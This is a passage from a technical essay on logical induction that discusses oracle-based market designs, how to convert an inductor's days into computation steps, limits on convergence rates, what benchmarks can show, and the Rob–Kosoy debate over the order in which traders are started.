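3. It queries the oracle about whether the trader may have exceeded its budget in some plausible world. If so, it ignores the trader and draws a string from its own distribution.
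4. If the trader is within its budget, the market runs it for up to f(t) steps. The trader outputs a logical statement B about the bits. If it runs out of time or outputs a contradiction, the market ignores it as in step 3.
5. The market draws a string from its own distribution, restricted to the strings that make B true. It does this one bit at a time and finds the probabilities it needs by binary search, with about l(t) + log l(t) + 2t + 7 queries for each. On day 10, with 100 bits, that is 134 queries.

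The bets work like a pool in which each trader spreads a dollar over the possible strings. If x is the true string, the trader receives its stake on x divided by the market's probability for x. A trader that outputs B spreads its dollar over the strings that make B true, in proportion to the market's probabilities. If B has a probability of 40%, the trader gains $1.50 if B is true and loses its dollar otherwise, the same result as buying 2.5 shares of B at 40 cents each.

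The market's distribution is the weighted average of the traders' stakes, apart from the coin flips in step 1 and small errors in the binary searches. The total payout is therefore almost equal to the total stake, whichever string is true, and the combined trader gains almost nothing. LIA has to search for prices with this property.

The strength the oracle needs is polynomial in t, l(t) and f(t). If f(t) = t^(log log t) and l(t) = 2t, each trader may run for about nine billion steps on day 1,000, and the oracle needs a strength of about 4 × 10¹⁵ steps, up to a constant factor.

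These figures leave out the work of answering the queries. The proof that reflective oracles exist uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, a generalization of Brouwer's. An ordinary program that replaced the oracle would have to find the fixed point itself. An exact replacement would also have to solve every problem in #P, because a query can reveal whether a random assignment satisfies a formula with probability greater than p. For a formula with n variables, n + 1 queries with different values of p are enough to find the exact number of solutions.

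How closely this design matches logical induction depends on two conjectures. The original traders with exact counterparts in the betting pool are those that never risk more than a dollar on a day's trade and whose formulas a program can evaluate in polynomial time. For example, selling one share of B has the same result as staking the price of ¬B on ¬B. Almost all the traders in Garrabrant and colleagues' proofs have such counterparts.

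The first conjecture is that such cautious traders can also replace the exceptions, which come from a theorem about learning from feedback and one about conditional probabilities. If so, the oracle market has all the proven properties of a logical inductor.

The second conjecture is that the two theories nevertheless differ. It states that some polynomial-time trader of the original kind can exploit an oracle market that withstands all polynomial-time traders of the new kind, and vice versa. One reason to expect a difference is that the new traders can choose their statements at random, which lets a short program place a mixture of bets too long for any polynomial-time trader to write out. Neither conjecture seems to have been proved or disproved.

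## How to judge claims about an inductor's speed

Most of the faster methods give up part of the logical induction criterion, such as fixed prices or the full range of traders. A claim that a reasoner is both efficient and a logical inductor may therefore rely on a weaker definition of "logical inductor". Even a true claim may be less useful than it sounds, because the criterion concerns an infinite sequence of days and a user sees only the first few.

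A "polynomial-time inductor" can mean one that withstands polynomial-time traders, which is the usual kind, or one that itself runs in polynomial time. It helps to check first which one a claim means. No logical inductor over Peano arithmetic runs in polynomial time, so anyone who claims to have one that does has changed the criterion or the theory.

### Converting days into steps

An inductor that withstands exponential-time traders is less powerful than it sounds, because every ordinary inductor contains one. We can extract it by keeping only the prices from days 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and so on, which are the days numbered 2^(2ⁿ), and renumbering those days 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on. If we do the same to the deductive process, the new market withstands every trader that takes at most c × 2^(nᶜ) steps on day n, for any constant c.

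To prove this, suppose that some exponential-time trader S exploits the renumbered market. The following trader T then exploits the original one:

1. On day m, T checks whether m equals 2^(2ⁿ) for some n. If it doesn't, T makes no trade.
2. If it does, T runs S on input n, changes the day numbers in S's formulas back to the original ones, and outputs the result.

T runs in polynomial time because m is so much larger than n. For example, if S takes 2^(n³) steps, it takes 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps for n = 10, and T has to run it on day 2¹⁰²⁴. From then on, S takes fewer steps than the day number. The same eventually holds for any other exponent in place of 3, since 2ⁿ outgrows every power of n.

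T also makes the same profits as S. Its holdings change only on the kept days, when they match S's. Between those days, the deductive process can only rule out plausible worlds, so T's holdings take no new values. If the value of S's holdings is bounded below but not above, the same is true of T's. But T is an ordinary e.c. trader, and no such trader exploits the original market, so S cannot exist.

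The converse is false because the prices on the kept days don't constrain the prices on other days. For example, a market can take its prices on days 4, 16, 256 and so on from an inductor that withstands exponential-time traders. On all other days, it can price "1 + 1 = 2" at $0 if the day is odd and $1 if it is even. The kept days still form an exponential-time inductor, but the full market's prices never converge, and a trader that buys one share on every odd day makes unlimited money without paying anything.

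Renumbering the days makes the traders stronger but does not make any computation faster. If the prices for day 65,536 take ten years to compute, they still take ten years when that day is renamed day 4. Any claim about what an inductor achieves by day n therefore needs to include the number of steps that day n takes.

Suppose a reasoner takes 2^(2ⁿ) steps on day n and runs on a computer that performs 10¹⁸ steps a second, roughly the speed of the largest supercomputers. (The running time is invented and is not an estimate for LIA.)

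| Day | Steps | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.3 × 10⁹ | 4 billionths of a second |
| 6 | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 18 seconds |
| 7 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | about 10¹³ years |

Day 7 would take almost 800 times the age of the universe, or about ten million years on a computer a million times faster. Nobody would see more than six days of prices from this reasoner, and by day 6 LIA has started only six traders.

### When learning early saves time

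The claim that inductors "outpace" deduction also needs to be converted from days to running time. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of a program prg that always outputs 0, 1 or 2, although no single proof covers every input. For each n, running the program proves the sentence "prg(n) is 0, 1 or 2". For large enough n, a logical inductor gives the nth sentence a high price by day n, however long prg takes to run.

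Using the prices instead of running prg saves time only if computing them takes fewer steps. Suppose prg takes n³ steps and the reasoner is the one in the table. For n = 6, running prg takes 216 steps and computing the prices takes 18 seconds.

A fairer comparison takes into account how far ahead the inductor looks. Garrabrant and colleagues note that an inductor also learns to believe sentence number 10n³ + 3 by day n, and that the same holds for any other polynomial. On day 6 that is sentence 2,163. Running prg on input 2,163 takes about 10 billion steps, or 10 billionths of a second, so computing the prices still takes almost two billion times as long.

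Slower programs can reverse the result. If prg takes 2ᵐ steps on input m, running it on input 10n³ + 3 takes longer than computing the day-n prices up to day 15, and less time from day 16 on. If it takes 2 to the power 2^(2ᵐ) steps, computing the prices is always faster. Every logical inductor has some computable running time, and some facts take longer than that to compute. Inductors therefore eventually outpace deduction in steps on sufficiently slow computations, though they may never do so on ordinary ones.

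The comparison should also include the program that lists the sentences. Garrabrant and colleagues compare such a program to Ramanujan, who produced many correct formulas without proofs, and the inductor to his colleague Hardy, who comes to trust him after verifying enough of them. Listing the formulas takes little computation, and the inductor uses its extra computation to judge which lists to trust.

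### Asking how many days learning takes

A claim that a reasoner "converges quickly" should include a number of days, but no program can calculate that number for every theorem. Garrabrant and colleagues prove this for a function that has to work for every margin of error. The following variation, derived here, shows that no program can do it even for a single margin of 25 cents.

Suppose a program f takes any sentence φ and returns a day. If φ is a theorem, its price stays above 75 cents after that day. If φ is not a theorem, the day can be anything. Another program could then use f to accept or reject every sentence:

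1. Calculate f(φ) and f(¬φ), and take the later day.
2. From the next day on, follow the prices of φ and ¬φ until at least one of them is 75 cents or less.
3. If ¬φ is at 75 cents or less, accept φ. Otherwise, reject it.

The second step always ends, because the two prices converge to values that add up to $1 and so cannot both stay above 75 cents. If φ is a theorem, its price stays above 75 cents, so the price of ¬φ must drop, and the program accepts φ. If ¬φ is a theorem, the program rejects φ for the same reason.

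Let σ be the sentence "the program rejects σ". If the program rejects σ, the theory can prove this by describing the program's run, so σ is a theorem and the program should have accepted it. If the program accepts σ, the theory can prove that too, so ¬σ is a theorem and the program should have rejected σ. Both cases lead to a contradiction, so f cannot exist.

The same limit applies to learning patterns. Suppose a program could take any efficient list of theorems and compute a day N after which the nth theorem's price on day n is always above 75 cents. Given a list that repeats a single theorem forever, the program would return the day that f was supposed to find.

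In the LessWrong discussion *some criticisms of the logical induction paper*, a commenter called Alex makes a similar argument about limiting prices. No computable function can determine how long an inductor must run to get within a given distance of a sentence's limiting price. Alex concludes that an efficient approximation might complete each day in a reasonable time and still never complete enough days to give accurate probabilities. Inductors learn many patterns before their prices approach the limits, but Alex objects that the theorems only guarantee that these patterns will hold eventually.

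The argument rules out a computable rate for all theorems, but there can be one for a limited class. Suppose the deductive process runs in polynomial time. A reasoner can then set the price of every released theorem to $1 and remain a logical inductor, since a trade at that price neither gains nor loses money in any plausible world. If a program can calculate a limit on the lengths of the proofs in some class, it can also calculate when their prices will reach $1. (This construction is derived here.)

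A rate is useless if it only guarantees that the reasoner will believe each theorem once its proof is available. A useful claim would specify a class of sentences and give a rate, measured in steps, that is faster than searching for their proofs.

Developers can limit the number of mistakes instead of the number of days, as Kosoy's finite-time inequality does. Such a limit can be computable because it does not specify when the mistakes happen. A reasoner allowed 23 mistakes might make 22 in the first month and the last one after a billion days.

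### What a benchmark can show

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that changing a market's prices on finitely many days does not affect whether it is a logical inductor.

The proof starts with two markets that have the same prices from day N onwards, and a trader T that exploits the first. T might fail to exploit the second because T's later trades can depend on prices from before day N. For instance, a trader might buy a number of shares each day equal to the price of φ on day 1. If that price is 0.5 in the first market but 0 in the second, the trader never trades in the second.

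Replacing every early price in T's formulas with its value in the first market solves the problem. If the reasoner prices only finitely many sentences a day, as LIA does, a finite table can hold these values, so the altered trader is still efficient. From day N on, the altered trader makes the same trades against the second market as T makes against the first.

The two traders' profits can then differ only because of the first N − 1 days, and by at most a fixed amount. If T trades at most ten shares a day and the markets differ on the first 100 days, the difference is at most $2,000. As with traders that start late, a bounded difference in profit does not change whether a trader exploits a market, so the altered trader exploits the second market.

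Every benchmark covers finitely many days. Two programs could both output whatever prices it records, after which one continues with LIA's prices and the other prices every sentence at 0 forever. The first is a logical inductor and the second is not, although their scores are identical. Therefore, only a proof about a program can show whether it meets the criterion, however perfect or absurd its benchmark prices are.

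Timing a program has the same limitation. Suppose a reasoner takes n^(log log n) steps on day n, with logarithms to base 2. No polynomial bounds this running time, but someone who timed the reasoner on days 100 and 1,000 and fitted a power of n would get an exponent of about 4.5. The running time stays below n⁵ until day 4,294,967,296, so even a billion days of timings could look polynomial.

Benchmarks are more useful for testing finite guarantees. If the developers prove that a trader can never gain more than $200, a single run in which it gains $250 shows an error in the proof or the program. A benchmark can also measure how good the prices were on the days it covered, whether or not they came from a logical inductor.

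The benchmark needs false sentences as well as true ones, because a function that assigns probability 1 to everything would get every true sentence right. Garrabrant and colleagues make this point about their theorem that an inductor learns to recognize programs that halt.

### Which traders come first

A correct proof that a reasoner meets the logical induction criterion doesn't show how it behaves on any given day. This is the main complaint of the critic who debated finite lists of traders with Kosoy and who gives his name as Rob in *some criticisms of the logical induction paper*.

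Rob argues that the criterion determines only whether a trader can make unlimited profit, not how quickly the reasoner corrects the mistake the trader exploits. The theorems derived from it therefore guarantee pointwise convergence but not uniform convergence. For any margin of error, there is a day by which the reasoner has corrected the mistake a given trader exploits to within that margin, but there may be no single day by which it has done so for every trader.

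On any day, LIA has started only finitely many traders and has not yet started infinitely many others. Someone who knows only that LIA eventually includes every trader cannot tell whether a particular one has started by day 1,000. That depends on the order of the list, and the criterion permits any computable order, including one that puts nonsense traders first.

Rob illustrates the problem with two ways of finding a root of a function. Newton's method uses the function's slope to improve each estimate. The other method lists all the fractions in an arbitrary order and tries one at each step. Both eventually get arbitrarily close to the root, but Rob describes the second as "trolling you" because it meets the technical requirement without serving its purpose.

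The square root of 2 shows how large the difference can be. Starting from 1, Newton's method gives 3/2, 17/12, 577/408 and 665857/470832 in four steps. The last fraction has an error of less than two trillionths. A search through the fractions between 1 and 2 in order of their denominators reaches it after about 67 billion attempts. In an arbitrary order, the search could take any number of attempts.

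Kosoy replies that uniform convergence is impossible for any learning method. In Bayesian inference, the speed of learning also depends on how probable the correct hypothesis was at the start. If two hypotheses make the same predictions for the first billion steps, nobody can tell which is correct before then.

This reply is right, and an argument derived here proves it using the sentences χₙ, each of which is true if its own price on day n is below 50 cents. After any day, however late, there are ten days far enough apart for the deductive process to settle each χₙ before the next one comes up. Some trader has the ten correct answers written into its program. The prices of these sentences approach 50 cents, so if the trader bets all its money each time, it roughly doubles its money with each bet and turns $1 into about $1,000. With 20 answers, it would make about a million dollars. So there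 is no day after which every trader's profit is small, and any limit on profit has to depend on the trader.

Separate guarantees for each trader are also stronger than they sound, because one trader can enforce many patterns at once. Consider a trader that examines n² pairs of sentences φ and ¬φ on day n, and buys

max(0, 0.95 − Pₙ(φ) − Pₙ(¬φ))

shares of both sentences in each pair. It never risks any money, since each pair of shares is worth exactly $1. If any pair costs 90 cents or less, the trader buys at least 0.05 shares of each sentence and gains at least half a cent. It would exploit the market if this happened on infinitely many days, so from some day on, all n² pairs cost more than 90 cents.

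If this were the twentieth trader on LIA's list, its profit limit of about $6.3 million would allow at most about 1.3 billion such days. The reasoner that stops after day 6 would never get far enough for this limit on days to matter.

Kosoy also rejects the comparison with listing fractions, because a search through all fractions will obviously get close to a root, but it is not obvious that any computable reasoner can withstand every e.c. trader. Kosoy sees LIA as a proof that one can. The results are asymptotic, meaning they describe only long-run behavior, but Kosoy replies that this is true of half of theoretical computer science. These are good reasons to value the theorem, but they provide no evidence about speed.

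Kosoy's answer to the problem of order is to put simple traders first. One can fix a programming language, give every program a time limit, and weight each trader by 2^(−length). The time limits make this ordering computable, which Rob had doubted. Putting simple traders first should help if useful patterns tend to have short descriptions, as Kosoy expects. Kosoy did not know whether different programming languages would lead to similar inductors.

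Starting traders in a good order cannot help a reasoner that completes very few days. If LIA starts one program a day in order of length, the first six are the two one-bit programs and the four two-bit programs. A practical design would have to start many useful traders at once, so someone would have to choose them.

These replies don't answer Rob's objection to the criterion itself, and Kosoy agrees that the criterion alone is too weak. The comparison with Bayesian inference also supports Rob. A Bayesian who states the starting probabilities can calculate a limit on future errors. LIA's developers can do the same once they have fixed the order and weights of the traders, but nobody can calculate such a limit knowing only that an algorithm is a logical inductor.

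Rob does not rule out that a faster version of LIA with a good ordering could work well, but he expects its success would have little to do with the criterion.

### The checks applied to an invented claim

Suppose a developer announces a polynomial-time logical inductor for Peano arithmetic that takes n³ steps on day n and converges quickly. In a 500-day test with one new theorem a day, it priced 95% of the theorems above 90 cents before their proofs appeared.

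1. Which traders does it withstand? A reasoner that takes n³ steps cannot withstand all polynomial-time traders. The developer explains that the traders run in linear time and write out their formulas in full. The known lower bounds allow this, but the result is not a logical inductor in the original sense.
2. How many steps did it save? The 500 days took about 16 billion steps in total. If a proof search needs 10 million steps per theorem, it could have proved all 500 in 5 billion. The reasoner was ahead of the proofs in days and behind them in steps.
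3. How quickly does it converge, and on which sentences? No computable rate can cover every theorem of Peano arithmetic. The developer could instead give a rate for a named class of theorems, or a limit on the number of mistakes.
4. What does the test show? It shows that the prices of these theorems were good on these 500 days, but not that the reasoner withstands linear-time traders, which requires a proof. The test also contained no false sentences, so a program that prices everything at $1 would have scored 100%.
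5. Who chose the traders, and when? If the developer put a trader that recognizes the test's theorems at the top of the list after seeing them, the score measures the developer's knowledge. A test on a new subject with the same list would be more informative.

If the developer can supply the missing proof, they can claim that linear-time traders cannot exploit the reasoner and that it gave high prices to 475 of 500 theorems, using about three times as many steps as proving all 500 would have taken.
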